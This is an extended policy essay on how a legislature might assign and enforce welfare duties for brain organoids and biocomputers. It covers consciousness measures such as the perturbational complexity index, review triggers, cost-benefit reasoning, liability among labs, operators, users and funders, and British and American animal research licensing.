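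Sustained oscillations, meaning rhythmic waves of activity across many neurons, have caused the most alarm. Researchers found that the electrical activity of six-month-old organoids resembled EEG recordings from premature babies born at 25 to 39 weeks. *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* (Lavazza, 2020) treats this resemblance as a sign that future organoids might feel pain. Jackson cites a warning that scientists know too little about how babies' brains are wired to draw firm conclusions. She also reports a dispute over whether electrical signs of consciousness in adults mean the same thing in infants, animals or organoids.

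A trigger based on oscillations would also encourage operators to avoid detecting them. An operator could record for only a few minutes at a quiet time of day, or suppress the rhythm with a drug. The regulator would need to fix the length and method of recording and require operators to keep the raw data.

### The perturbational complexity index

The perturbational complexity index is one of the best-tested measures of consciousness in people who cannot speak or move. Doctors activate a patch of the patient's cortex with a magnetic pulse to the head and use EEG to record how the activity spreads. In deep sleep or under most anaesthetics, the response stays near the patch or spreads as a simple wave. When someone is awake or dreaming, it spreads widely and different regions respond differently.

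The calculation has four steps:

1. Software estimates from the EEG how active each part of the cortex was at each moment after the pulse.
2. It compares that activity with the period before the pulse and marks each place and moment 1 if the change was statistically significant and 0 if it was not.
3. A compression algorithm, similar to those that shrink computer files, counts the distinct patterns in the resulting grid of ones and zeros.
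4. The software divides this count by roughly what a random grid would produce if it had the same size and the same share of ones.

If *c* is the number of patterns, *L* is the number of entries in the grid and *p* is the share of entries that are ones, then

PCI = (*c* × log₂ *L*) / (*L* × *H*), where *H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

In a hypothetical grid with 10,000 entries, half of them ones, *H* is 1. The index is about 0.20 if the algorithm finds 150 patterns and about 0.40 if it finds 300. Repetitive responses score near 0 and random ones near 1.

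Silvia Casarotto's team calibrated the index on 150 people who were conscious or unconscious at the time, including some who woke and described a dream. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the two groups without error. The same cut-off then correctly identified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients, who show faint but definite signs of awareness, as conscious.

Researchers have proposed adapting such measures for organoids, and electrodes could easily deliver the pulse. But the cut-off of 0.31 works because the team could check it against people's reports. Organoids can't report anything, so nobody knows what cut-off would apply to them. The score would also depend on the number and position of the electrodes and the strength of the pulse, which an operator could adjust until the result looked reassuring.

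The index also compares different states of a human brain, which doctors already know can be conscious. An organoid might produce a complex response without feeling anything, and a simple animal might score low even though it feels something. Even an accurate result would only indicate consciousness, whereas a welfare duty depends on whether experiences are good or bad. Regulators could still use the index to detect changes in a system if the operator always measured it the same way.

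### What crossing the threshold could bring

The mildest consequence is monitoring. An operator would measure the system at regular intervals, keep the recordings and report changes. Monitoring costs relatively little and produces evidence that nobody has yet, but it does not protect a system that is already suffering.

A welfare duty would require the operator to change how it treats the system. Niikawa and colleagues adapt rules from animal research. Under their proposal, researchers could use organoids capable of good or bad experiences only if simpler material would not do and the expected benefits justified the possible harm. They would also have to use as few organoids as possible, and neither harm them more nor give them a greater capacity for suffering than the research required. These rules are easier to apply to an experiment with a definite aim than to a company that rents out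 neurons for whatever its customers want to try.

Mikeda proposes a scheme for AI that combines fixed thresholds with a sliding scale. As evidence grew that a system could have good or bad experiences, developers would first have to avoid needlessly activating unpleasant signals, then monitor the system's welfare, and finally promote it. The system's welfare would also count for more in each decision as the evidence grew. A regulator could use the same structure for hybrid systems but would need different indicators.

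The most severe consequence is prohibition. Birch says that if research creates sentience candidates, a moratorium or indefinite ban on making that type of organoid may be appropriate. According to Jackson, some American neuroscientists wanted to act sooner, and in 2019 they called for a complete moratorium on brain organoid research until scientists had effective ways to screen for consciousness.

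Ishida and colleagues reject a ban on organoid research based on a remote possibility of sentience. Scientists already experiment on mice, which are certainly sentient, so forbidding research on organoids merely because they might be sentient would be inconsistent. A ban could also increase suffering if researchers went back to using animals. They recommend proportionality, under which researchers would need a stronger justification the closer their organoids came to sentience, and would have to show that no less troubling method would work.

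### The case for not building such systems

The argument from animal research is strong for medicine but much weaker for computing. A lab studying epilepsy may have to choose between an organoid and a mouse, but a customer who wants to classify handwritten digits can use an ordinary chip.

One proposal, published under a pseudonym, is a global moratorium on the widespread commercial sale of biocomputers such as the CL1. It leaves open whether research should continue. Its author accepts that current devices may have little or no moral value, but worries that competition would worsen the treatment of later ones. Companies that treated possibly conscious tissue well would have higher costs than those that didn't, as happened with factory farming. It is also easier to restrict an industry before it has many customers and investors.

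This proposal is weak because it depends on whether a system is sold. It would stop a company from selling a flat culture that almost certainly feels nothing, while a university could keep building a far more complex assembloid. It would also stop companies from selling the CL1 for drug research, where it might replace some animal tests. A narrower ban would apply only to commercial computing with systems that had triggered a review. That would cost the industry little today, because its main products are simple, and investors would know in advance which designs to avoid.

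Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made a broader argument about software in a September 2026 essay against building conscious superintelligence. He then defended the essay in a post that the L.A. Times covered in *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it*. He says there is no evidence that current AI systems are conscious. If conscious AI is possible, he thinks building it would be reckless and that developers have "no right whatsoever" to create a new species of conscious beings. If consciousness began to emerge during training, he would call for everyone to stop until developers could remove it.

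Suleyman's argument may apply with more force to living neurons, though he was not discussing them. Some philosophers doubt that a computer program could ever be conscious, but almost everyone accepts that neurons can support consciousness when they form a brain. His other worry, that a company might train an AI to believe it has an inner life, has no obvious equivalent in a dish of cells.

Anthropic, the AI company that Suleyman criticised, treats the consciousness of its models as an open question and pays for research on it. A supporter of that approach could reply that Suleyman's rule of stopping at the first sign of consciousness depends on the same research, because developers would need to know what the signs are. Another reply is that people also create sentient beings when they breed animals, which most people don't think is always wrong. They judge it by how the animals live and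 why they are bred. That judgment is harder to make about an organoid, because nobody knows what makes its life go well, whereas a farmer roughly knows this about a calf.

Scientists might deliberately build such a system to study how consciousness arises. *'Consciousnessoids'* raises the possibility of doing this by assembling separately grown brain regions. It says that experimenting on human organoids suspected of being partly conscious would be ethically very disputable. It suggests using organoids from other primates, but notes that these could also become conscious and feel pain. Such an experiment could give regulators the test they lack, but the assembled tissue might suffer in the process. A complete ban is hardest to justify for experiments like this, though regulators have good reason to require specific approval for them.

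### Applying a two-stage trigger

A regulator could combine measurable triggers with expert judgement. In the first stage, an operator would have to submit a system for review if it met any of three conditions:

- it has more than a million living neurons that exchange signals;
- it contains brainstem, limbic or pain-pathway tissue, or joins thalamus to cortex;
- it is inside a living animal.

In the second stage, reviewers would decide whether the system was a sentience candidate. The welfare duty would cover sentience candidates, while systems classed as investigation priorities would need monitoring. The limit of one million is illustrative and roughly based on a bee's brain.

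A flat culture of 200,000 neurons, about the number that played Doom, needs no review because it is well below the limit, contains none of the listed tissue and is not in an animal. Its ability to play a game makes no difference. If the operator linked six such cultures so that they exchanged signals, together they would have 1.2 million neurons and would need review.

The assembloid in the invented case has two million neurons, so the company must submit it for review. If it is all cortex, it has no brainstem or pain pathway, and reviewers would probably find no realistic possibility of sentience. They might still call it an investigation priority because of its size and the feedback it receives. The company would then have to monitor it and return for another review before adding a new region or a robot body. If the assembloid already joined thalamus to cortex and included a pain pathway,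 the reviewers' decision would be much harder.

An assembloid in a rat would always go to review. If its neurons connected to the rat's brainstem, it might satisfy the wording of Birch's rule. But the rat was sentient before the operation, so its sleep and waking do not show that the human tissue feels anything separately. It is better to treat the rat and the transplant as one sentient system, which the law on animal experiments already protects, and to check whether the tissue changes what the rat feels. Researchers can check this by observing the rat's behaviour. Kataoka and colleagues cite an experiment in which mice with human organoids showed a heightened fear response.

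Some philosophers think a sentient transplant would be a separate victim. *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals* reports Lavazza's argument that it would resemble a person who could survive only while attached to another body, and that creating it would violate human dignity. This argument depends on the tissue having its own experiences rather than contributing to the rat's. Nobody knows how to test that, so reviewers could reasonably demand a stronger justification for large transplants than for small ones.

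### Whether precautions are worth their cost

Suppose that reviewers put the chance that the invented assembloid is sentient at 1%, and that special care would cost £100. If care would prevent a harm worth *V* to a sentient system, its expected benefit is 1% of *V*. The care is worth buying if

0.01 × *V* > £100, which means *V* > £10,000.

So the harm prevented must be valued at more than £10,000. If the care would prevent only half of the harm, the total harm must be valued at more than £20,000. Mikeda cites an argument by the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long that a chance of about one in a thousand is enough to warrant moral consideration when the possible harm is severe. At that probability, £100 of care would have to prevent harm valued at more than £100,000.

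It is hard to say whether the harm is worth that much. Economists often value human suffering by asking people what they would pay to avoid it, or by observing the risks they accept for higher wages. Neither method works for an assembloid, which can't answer questions or choose a job. Nobody knows how intense its experiences would be, how long they would last, or whether a minute of them would matter as much as a minute of a mouse's pain. The 1% is also a guess, since there is no record of past cases to calculate it from.

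The number of systems matters too. If a company ran 1,000 identical assembloids, probably either all of them would be sentient or none would. Caring for them would cost £100,000, with a 99% chance of protecting nobody and a 1% chance of protecting a thousand sentient beings. The break-even value for each system would still be £10,000, but a government might pay more than this calculation justifies to avoid a small chance of suffering on that scale.

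The calculation is more useful for comparing precautions. If an operator could shorten the bursts of unpredictable stimulation after a wrong answer for £1 per system, the break-even value at a 1% chance of sentience would fall to £100, though someone would still have to guess that the bursts caused the suffering.

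## Choosing between the lab, the funder, the operator and the user

Suppose reviewers have classed the hypothetical assembloid as a sentience candidate. Nobody has shown that it or any real hybrid system feels anything, but a welfare duty now applies, and the legislature has to decide who carries it. The lab, the funder, the company, the user and the donor all have some connection to the assembloid, and each can give a decent reason why somebody else should look after it.

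### Grounds for making someone responsible

Parents are responsible for a child partly because they brought it into the world, and the same could be true of whoever makes a being that might suffer. Mestre, Astobiza and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics and responsibility in biohybrid robotics research*, draw a similar view from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote about the duties that come with powerful technology. On their reading, robots built partly from living tissue would have value in themselves, and we would have a duty to protect a form of life we had engineered.

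In the invented case, this ground makes the lab responsible, along with the funder and the company that put the tissue on a chip. The donor's cells were necessary too, but the donor did not decide to make anything. Similarly, under UK law, a man who donates sperm through a licensed clinic does not become the child's legal father.

A duty based on creating the assembloid would stay with the lab even when the lab could no longer help it. Once the company has the tissue, the lab can't feed it or stop a customer from mistreating it. Creation is still a good reason to hold the lab responsible for what it did before the handover, such as including a pain pathway that the research did not need.

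Control is a better reason than blame for giving someone the daily work of caring for the assembloid. A duty of care requires action, so people who can't act are a poor choice even if they are to blame for the situation. By this stage, only the company and the user have any control over the assembloid.

It also seems fair that whoever profits from the assembloid should pay for its care, but profit doesn't determine who should provide that care. The company collects the rent, the user gets the computing, the lab may get publications and a sale price, and the funder gets the research it wanted. If a charity took over the assembloid purely to care for it, the charity would make no profit, yet it would be the only organisation able to keep the tissue fed.

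The lab, the company and the user each know different things about the assembloid. Mestre and colleagues point out that two biohybrid robots made by identical processes may still differ, because scientists have no laws that predict how living cells will interact. So although the lab's file shows how the assembloid began, the company's recordings are a better guide to its present state. The lab can also hand over its file. A rule that gave the duty to whoever knew most would encourage each party to avoid learning about the assembloid.

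The public funder probably has the most money. The operator might be a start-up with few assets besides its equipment, and the user could be a drug firm or a student. But a funder that had to pay for whatever happened to its grantees' tissue years later might well stop funding organoid research, including medical research. A regulator can require insurance or a deposit instead, so it doesn't have to assign the duty to whoever has the most money.

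These grounds favour different parties. The lab made the assembloid, the company and the user control and profit from it, and the funder is best able to pay for its care. Control should count for most in assigning a duty to provide care. The other grounds are more useful for deciding who must supply information or money.

### Why sharing the duty equally fails

A legislature could avoid choosing by making all five parties responsible together. But this raises what philosophers call the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a harm, each may play too small a part in it to do anything about it.

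Suppose a harm to the assembloid would cost 100, and any one of the five parties could prevent it by spending 30. If the law divides the loss equally, each party bears 20. None of them will spend 30 to save 20, so the harm occurs. A single party liable for the full 100 would spend the 30.

All five could be better off if each paid 6 towards the precaution. But each would do better still if only the other four paid, and in the invented case most of them have never met. *Future Ethics* (2026), a paper from the research project Biohybrid Futures, describes ethical failure in biohybrid robotics similarly. Researchers and institutions may privately accept a principle but not act on it unless they are confident that others will too. The paper's recommendations include public commitments and "ethical observatories". These might help labs agree on standards, but someone still has to respond when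 a pump fails at night.

The five parties probably also differ in their ability to prevent a harm. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. Suppose prevention would cost the company 30, the user 50 and the lab 80, and the funder and donor couldn't prevent the harm at all. If the company is liable, it prevents the harm for 30, whereas a liable lab spends 80 unless it can pay the company to do it for less.

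Which party can prevent a harm at the lowest cost depends on the harm. The company can best prevent a pump failure. The lab can best prevent pain from an unnecessary pain pathway, because it could have left the pathway out. The user is probably best placed to prevent harm from a badly chosen pattern of pulses, or the company is if its software can block the pattern.

Calabresi was mostly concerned with accidents whose victims can notice an injury and sue. An assembloid can't do either, nor can it take precautions or bargain with the company. If four out of five harms go unnoticed, a company that is liable for 100 expects to pay only 0.2 × 100 = 20. That is less than the 30 it would spend on prevention, so making one party liable no longer gives it a financial reason to prevent the harm.

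To restore the incentive, the regulator would have to raise the penalty above 150 or the chance of detection above 30%. A higher penalty is cheaper to administer, but a small company can't pay more than it has, and a court may hesitate to punish heavily for a harm that nobody can demonstrate. The duty should therefore concern conduct that an inspector can check from records, such as whether the company kept within a limit on stimulation, rather than whether the assembloid suffered.

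### How the Animal Welfare Act chooses a responsible person

Like hybrid systems, animals can't sue, and several people often share the care of one. Under section 3 of the UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare Act 2006*, a person is responsible for an animal if they own it or are in charge of it, even temporarily. An owner always remains responsible, so if they leave their dog at a kennel for a fortnight, both they and the kennel are responsible for it. If a child under 16 is responsible for a rabbit, so is the adult who has actual care and control of the child.

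Section 9 requires a responsible person to take reasonable steps to meet the animal's needs, to the extent that good practice requires. Those needs include a suitable environment and diet, the chance to behave normally, any need to live with or apart from other animals, and protection from pain, suffering, injury and disease. Which steps are reasonable depends on the circumstances, so the kennel has to feed the dog, while the owner has to choose a decent kennel and tell the staff about the dog's medication. Under section 4, a responsible person can also commit an offence by letting someone else cause the animal unnecessary suffering, or by failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

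Holding both the owner and the kennel responsible avoids the problem of many hands because each can commit a separate offence and face a separate penalty, rather than a share of one. The kennel therefore still has reason to act when the owner is also responsible.

Section 9 is also a better model for hybrid systems than the main cruelty offence in section 4. To prove cruelty, a prosecutor must show that the animal suffered and that the accused knew, or should have known, that it was likely to. Nobody could prove that about an assembloid. Under section 9, the prosecutor need only show that a responsible person failed to take reasonable steps to meet the animal's needs, so a person can break the law before the animal suffers.

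The Act is a model that regulators would have to adapt. It does not cover human organoids, and the Animal Legal & Historical Center, an American legal archive, notes that it does not protect animals lawfully used in research. Some of the needs it lists also make little sense for an assembloid, which has no normal behaviour. There is no established good practice for the welfare of neurons on a chip, so a regulator would have to write some, probably beginning with nutrients, temperature and limits on stimulation.

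### When the person in charge is on another continent

A court might decide that a customer who uses a biocomputer remotely is temporarily in charge of its neurons, but the customer could do very little for them. People in charge of an animal are usually near it, so a kennel worker who shouts at a dog can see it cower, whereas the remote customer sends code from a browser and receives a record of electrical activity. Cortical Labs tells customers on its *Cortical Cloud* page that there is "no need to manage any infrastructure" and that they can run code on several CL1 units at once.

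The operator may not know enough to look after the tissue's welfare. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, FinalSpark's users do not have to disclose how they intend to use its organoids. An operator with that policy could see its tissue behaving strangely without knowing what the customer was trying to do, and a customer unfamiliar with the tissue's normal activity could cause a problem.

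Several customers may also use the same tissue. FinalSpark offers one plan with four shared organoids and another with four dedicated ones. Suppose six customers sharing an organoid each give it ten minutes of unpredictable stimulation in a day. Each might reasonably consider ten minutes harmless, but the organoid receives an hour, and only the operator can add up the total.

Sometimes no person chooses the pulses. ScienceBlog reported that FinalSpark had connected its platform to a large language model that can design and run experiments autonomously. The 2006 Act extends a child's duty to the adult in control of the child, because the child can't reasonably carry it alone. By the same reasoning, a legislature could treat anyone who sets an AI system to work on living neurons as having chosen the pulses it sends.

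Remote access gives the operator an advantage over a kennel, because every pulse passes through the operator's equipment. The operator can limit a pulse's strength, log it and cut off a customer immediately. That often makes the operator the party that can most easily prevent harm, even harm that a user chooses. But limiting strength would not be enough. The DishBrain team relied on unpredictable stimulation after a miss, and a voltage limit can't distinguish a predictable pattern from a random one. The operator therefore needs users to explain what feedback they plan to give.

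The same firm can have different roles in different sales. A customer who buys a CL1 and grows neurons for it is the operator, while Cortical Labs is only the equipment's manufacturer. If the customer rents access through the cloud, Cortical Labs is the operator. The company also offers to run whole experiments for customers, where it both keeps the cells alive and delivers the stimulation. The duty should go to whoever does the work, whatever the contract calls them.

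### What the companies' terms require

Cortical Labs' *End User License Agreement* for the CL1 gives users some ethical duties. They may use the CL1 only for research and education, must not use it for "unethical purposes" such as creating autonomous weapons, and must follow ethical standards, including those on the "ethical treatment of biological materials". The agreement doesn't define ethical treatment, and no accepted standard covers the welfare of cultured neurons, so a user could probably comply without doing anything for the cells.

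In this agreement, Cortical Labs accepts no comparable duty towards the neurons. It guarantees its products against material defects for twelve months and offers repair, replacement or a refund. It excludes liability for indirect losses and requires users to cover any claims arising from their own breaches of the agreement. The company can end the licence of a user who breaks the terms, which could protect the tissue, but the agreement does not require it to do so.

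Three clauses would also cause trouble for a regulator. The customer owns the data, and the company reserves only the right to collect anonymised usage data, so an inspector might have to get the full recordings from a customer abroad. Users may not disclose the company's trade secrets to third parties without written consent, which might discourage them from reporting problems. The agreement gives Cortical Labs ownership of the "hardware, software, and documentation" without mentioning the living cells. If the law always made the owner responsible, as it does for a dog, the parties could argue about who owned the neurons.

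FinalSpark's *Terms of Use* for a free public demonstration, in which an organoid steers a virtual butterfly, contain even less. Visitors supply an email address and must not misuse the site. FinalSpark disclaims liability for any damage, and Swiss law governs disputes. The terms make no provision for the organoid's welfare. They do not cover FinalSpark's paid platform, which costs universities at least $1,000 a month but is free for selected projects.

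The industry addresses moral status more carefully in its academic writing than in its contracts. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs wrote *The Technology, Opportunities and Challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence* with Gyngell and other colleagues, including academic ethicists. They think it is necessary to look for measurements that show when a neural system may deserve moral attention. They list several candidates, including the perturbational complexity index, but warn that systems without consciousness could meet the same mathematical criteria.

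The paper also cites a "subsidiarity principle", under which researchers should run tests on whatever has the lowest moral status. Kagan and colleagues use it to argue for testing on neuron cultures instead of animals. The same principle would require an operator to use the simplest tissue that can do a customer's task. A company could sensibly commit to this, but the paper does not bind its authors' employers.

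A cell engineering facility at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) makes purchasers responsible for obtaining a biological use authorisation and ethics board approval before they order cells. A researcher may therefore need more permission to buy cells than to rent neurons that are already playing a game, although these approvals mainly concern safety and human research subjects rather than the cells' welfare.

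Mestre and colleagues consider it an open question whether self-regulation is enough for biohybrid robotics. They searched for publications on biohybrid devices in 2023 and found 1,648. Only eleven mentioned ethics in the title, abstract or keywords, and five of those were relevant, so a company that wanted to adopt an outside standard would have had few to choose from. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says that commercial research may lack the established ethics review that universities have.

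### Four ways to allocate the duty

Suppose the assembloid contains a pain pathway, and the lab knew this but did not tell the company. One night, a user's program sends the tissue unpredictable bursts for nine hours. The company's monitors record unusual activity, but nobody checks them until morning. Nobody can say whether the assembloid felt anything, but the lab, the company and the user each failed to take a simple precaution. The legal result depends on how the legislature has assigned the duty.

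If the company alone is responsible, the regulator knows whom to hold to account and the company has a strong reason to watch its monitors. The rule is easy to enforce and solves the problem of many hands. But the lab has no legal reason to mention the pain pathway, and the user can ignore the tissue's welfare unless the contract requires otherwise. If the company knew what to ask, it could protect itself by refusing tissue that arrived without a full record.

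Under **joint liability**, the regulator could recover the whole cost from any of the parties, which could then claim shares from the others. This helps if some of them have no money. In the earlier calculation, if two of the five were insolvent, the other three would each bear about 33, so spending 30 on prevention would be worthwhile. But each would still prefer one of the other two to spend it. The regulator would also tend to pursue whoever was solvent and nearby. In the invented case, that means the university or the funder, although neither could have stopped the program that night.

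If duties were divided by function, the lab would answer for withholding information, the company for ignoring its monitors and the user for running the program. This fits what each of them did wrong. It also fits the field, which Mestre and colleagues describe as a network of institutions that make their own decisions but depend on one another. They ask whether to prioritise individual or collective responsibility but don't answer. However, some tasks fall outside every function. Perhaps nobody is responsible for checking whether a particular program suits a particular piece of tissue. The 2006 Act lets ministers make regulations to improve coordination between people with different welfare functions, and a hybrid systems law would need a similar power.

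**The duty could pass on transfer.** The lab would carry the duty while it kept the assembloid, and the company would take on the duty at delivery. Suppliers already attach conditions that follow cells from one holder to the next. A stem cell licence published by the Jackson Laboratory, an American research institute, requires anyone who passes the material on to give the recipient a copy of the terms. That condition protects commercial rights, but a welfare duty could be passed on in the same way.

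Careless definitions can break such a chain. CiRA Foundation's *Terms and Conditions* (2025) for stem cells define the supplied "Material" to exclude any cells the customer produces from it by differentiation, the process that turns stem cells into specialised cells such as neurons. A welfare duty that used this definition would end when the stem cells became brain tissue. A chain can also impose very few obligations. The repository of the American neurological institute NINDS says researchers should follow the stem cell society's ethical standards where they apply, but those standards exempt organoids from specialised oversight.

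Labs could also use legal transfers to escape the duty. A lab that no longer wanted to pay for an assembloid could give it to a shell company with no staff. To prevent this, the lab should remain responsible until a competent operator has accepted both the tissue and the duty in writing. Renting out access should not count as a transfer, because the customer never takes over the tissue's care.

The best arrangement combines three of these models. The operator should carry the main duty, including any task the law has not given to someone else. The lab and the user should have narrower duties based on what they alone know or decide. If the tissue moves to a new operator, the main duty should move with it. If someone other than the operator owns the assembloid, that owner should have to choose a competent operator and step in if that operator fails. Joint liability would add little and would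 deter funders.

Operators can fairly complain that this arrangement puts most of the burden on the companies that look after the tissue. A company could respond by moving its living systems into a poorly funded subsidiary. The arrangement also lets a business that earns money from stimulating neurons decide when to stop. Outside supervision can deal with both problems better than giving the duty to someone who doesn't control the system.

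### Users abroad

An English regulator can inspect the company, but it has no power to enter a customer's premises in another country, where inspectors would find little except a laptop. The customer could also give a false name or rent access on behalf of someone else. If the regulator fined the customer, courts in the customer's country would generally not enforce the fine.

The operator must therefore be responsible for what it allows foreign users to do, much as the 2006 Act requires a responsible person to take reasonable steps to stop others from causing suffering. Before granting access, the operator should check the customer's identity and get a description of the task and planned feedback. Its contract should let it keep full logs and show them to the regulator, unlike the current CL1 agreement. It should also have someone on duty at night who can stop a program.

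A company shouldn't have to detect every lie a customer tells. If it checked the customer, limited the stimulation and watched the recordings, it took reasonable steps and should have a defence. But it should not be able to plead ignorance if it asked no questions about the task.

Companies can also recover money abroad more easily than regulators can. The CL1 agreement requires disputes to go to binding arbitration in Melbourne, and most countries have joined the New York Convention, a treaty that requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards in most circumstances. An operator could write stimulation limits into its contract and claim its losses from a customer who broke them. That would give the customer a reason to follow the limits even where the regulator has no power.

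The opposite case is harder because if an English university rents neurons in Melbourne, an English regulator can reach the user but not the operator. The regulator could allow British users to rent only from operators that meet British standards, much as the Nuffield Council wants tissue banks to refuse exports for unacceptable research. But someone can rent neurons through a browser without telling anyone, so the regulator would depend on universities and funders to notice these rentals.

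In November 2025, neuroscientists, ethicists and lawyers called for a continuing international process to guide the field, arguing that more centralised oversight made sense because so much of the research crosses borders. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics supports their call. Such a process could produce a common standard for operators, but national regulators would still have to inspect them.

### Who would owe what

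The table applies the combined arrangement to the invented assembloid, assuming reviewers have classed it as a sentience candidate. The duties are proposals, and no country currently imposes them for the tissue's own sake.

| Party | Duty | When it applies | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company (operator) | Keep the tissue in suitable conditions, monitor it, limit and log stimulation, check users, and do anything necessary that no other party has to do | From accepting the assembloid until another competent operator accepts it | It controls the tissue and all access to it |
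| Lab | Avoid creating an unnecessary capacity for suffering, and give the company a full record of how it made the tissue | As operator until the handover; afterwards, only to pass on relevant new findings | It made the assembloid and knows how |
| User | Describe the task and feedback truthfully, stay within the limits, and report unusual responses | While it has access | It chooses the pulses and benefits from the results |
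| Funder | Include welfare and transfer terms in the grant conditions | When it awards the grant | It can influence the design before the tissue exists |
| Owner, if not the company | Choose a competent operator and step in if it fails | For as long as it owns the tissue | It can decide who keeps the tissue |
| Donor | None | Never | The donor neither made the assembloid nor controls it |

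## Licensing and inspecting the people who keep the systems

An operator with the main welfare duty also earns money each time a customer stimulates the tissue, so someone outside the company has to decide what it may do and check that it complies. Britain already does this for animal experiments under the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986*. Doing the same for an assembloid in a dish would take new legislation.

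### How the 1986 Act licenses animal research

The Act applies to any scientific procedure that may hurt or distress an animal at least as much as a skilfully inserted needle. It requires separate licences for the premises, the project and each person who carries out procedures. The Animals in Science Regulation Unit, the part of the Home Office that enforces the Act, reports that Great Britain had 134 licensed establishments, 2,315 active project licences and 13,311 active personal licences at the end of 2024.

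Personal licence holders are responsible for what they do to the animal. The project licence holder directs them, and commits an offence by letting them go beyond the approved programme. The establishment licence holder is responsible for the building and its staff.

The establishment must also name people to look after the animals. The Home Office's *Guidance on the operation of the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* (2014) describes a named animal care and welfare officer, often a senior technician, who makes sure a competent person checks every animal at least once a day. A named vet advises on health and pain relief. If an animal is in trouble and the vet can't reach the researcher, the vet must have it cared for or, if necessary, killed humanely. Neither the officer nor the vet should have a conflict of interest. At least three people should share the roles of welfare officer,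 vet and the three kinds of licence holder, so that researchers can't supervise themselves.

Before granting a project licence, the Home Office must decide whether the expected benefit to people, animals or the environment justifies the suffering. It also checks the project against three principles known as the 3Rs. Replacement means using a non-animal method where one would work, reduction means using as few animals as possible, and refinement means causing them as little suffering as possible.

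Officials classify each procedure as mild, moderate, severe or "non-recovery", meaning the animal never wakes from the anaesthetic. The criteria come from an EU directive, whose examples include an ear biopsy (mild), surgery with proper pain relief (moderate) and electric shocks that the animal can't escape (severe). The licence then sets a limit, normally a humane end-point, which is a sign, such as a certain weight loss, at which the researcher must stop. If an animal passes the limit or seems likely to, the project licence holder must tell the Home Office as soon as possible. The Home Office can suspend a project licence immediately if animals need urgent protection, and the holder has no right to appeal.

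The Act protects animals by type and stage of development, so nobody has to prove that a particular rat can feel. A mammal fetus, for example, gains protection in the last third of gestation. The Home Office even counts a decerebrate animal, whose higher brain a researcher has removed or disconnected, as protected while its circulation continues. A law on hybrid systems could similarly require a licence for any system that reviewers had classed as a sentience candidate, and inspectors would not have to reassess that classification at every visit.

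Other parts of the Act would need changing. For example, it forbids performing procedures as a public exhibition, which would rule out a British version of FinalSpark's free butterfly demonstration if the organoid became a sentience candidate.

### American facilities and American funders

The United States has two overlapping systems. The federal Animal Welfare Act covers research facilities, animal dealers, exhibitors such as zoos, and carriers. Dealers and exhibitors need a licence from the Department of Agriculture, while research facilities only have to register. The department must inspect each research facility at least once a year, but the Act does not let it regulate the design of experiments. Federal inspectors therefore do not weigh a project's harms against its benefits, as the Home Office does. Instead, an animal-care committee at each institution reviews its projects.

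Whether the other system applies depends on who funds the research. Before a university can spend a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) on animal research, a senior official must sign an assurance that the university will follow the Public Health Service's policy on animal care. The policy covers all live vertebrates and requires the university to report serious or continuing breaches. If the university breaks its promise, the NIH can refuse to pay for the work, suspend the grant or withdraw its approval of the assurance.

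This lets the funder enforce standards of care without providing the care itself. The university looks after the mice and remains responsible for them if NIH money stops. The threat of losing grants is powerful because universities depend on them, but it has little effect on a company that doesn't want one. In the invented case, the funder could require the university to sign an assurance for the assembloid and to transfer it only to an operator that accepted the same terms. If the company later broke those terms, the funder could penalise the university for a careless transfer but could not go in and repair the pump.

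In 2000 the Department of Agriculture settled a lawsuit by agreeing to start regulating rats, mice and birds bred for research under the Animal Welfare Act. Congress excluded these animals from the Act in 2002. NIH policy still protects mice in the laboratories it funds, but mice in a privately funded company may have no federal welfare protection. Congress did not base the exclusion on any finding that mice can't suffer. A law on hybrid systems could fail in the same way if the industry persuaded legislators to exempt the tissue it used most.

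### What inspections find, and what happens next

The Animals in Science Regulation Unit confirmed 146 breaches at 45 British establishments in 2024. Nine were failures to provide food or water, and 54 were other failures of care. The 146 breaches involved 22,204 animals, but 15,577 of these were in one facility where the temperature and humidity controls had failed. Only five animals in that facility suffered as a result. The number of animals involved is therefore a poor measure of harm. Cruelty Free International's *Huge increase in reported number of animals harmed* reported an 860% rise for 2023, most of which came from a single case.

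The unit measures harm by counting the animals that experienced more than brief, mild suffering. It counted 189 in 2024, down from 553 the year before. Animal Free Research UK's *Take Action* calculates that at least 542 animals died or were put down after breaches in 2024. Both figures could be right, because a quick death may involve little suffering. A regulator of hybrid systems would have to decide whether the death of tissue counts as a harm when nothing suggests the tissue was in distress.

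Establishments reported 101 of the 146 breaches themselves, and another 36 emerged from the reports that project licence holders must send when an animal passes a limit. Audits found only four. The unit reasonably regards self-reporting as a sign of a healthy culture, since a laboratory that wanted to hide its mistakes wouldn't report them. But because audits found so few breaches, the unit would probably miss many at a laboratory that kept quiet.

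It audited 68 establishments that year, usually in a one-day visit. Ten of the audits were unannounced, the same number as in 2022, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Animal Experiments* (2026). At that rate, an establishment could expect a surprise visit about once every 13 years. The RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, complains that audits focus on processes and paperwork rather than the animals. The government plans more unannounced audits, but the minister argued in another answer on Parallel Parliament that the number of audits should not be equated with their impact.

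Staffing limits how closely the unit can examine licence applications and check compliance. At the end of 2024 it had the equivalent of about eight full-time inspectors for licensing and four for compliance. It granted 472 new project licences that year and amended 905, or roughly 170 decisions for each licensing inspector. In the Commons debate *Animals in Science Regulation Unit* (Hansard, 2026), the minister said the unit would have 22 inspectors in total by March 2026.

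Penalties were light. In 110 of the 146 cases, the only remedy was advice from an inspector. The unit also sent 36 letters of reprimand and issued two compliance notices, but it suspended or revoked no licences as a penalty. Several MPs considered this too lenient. Their criticism is fair in the cases where animals starved, but harsher penalties for every mistake would discourage the reporting that the system depends on. A sensible compromise would be to punish people much more severely for concealing a mistake than for reporting one honestly.

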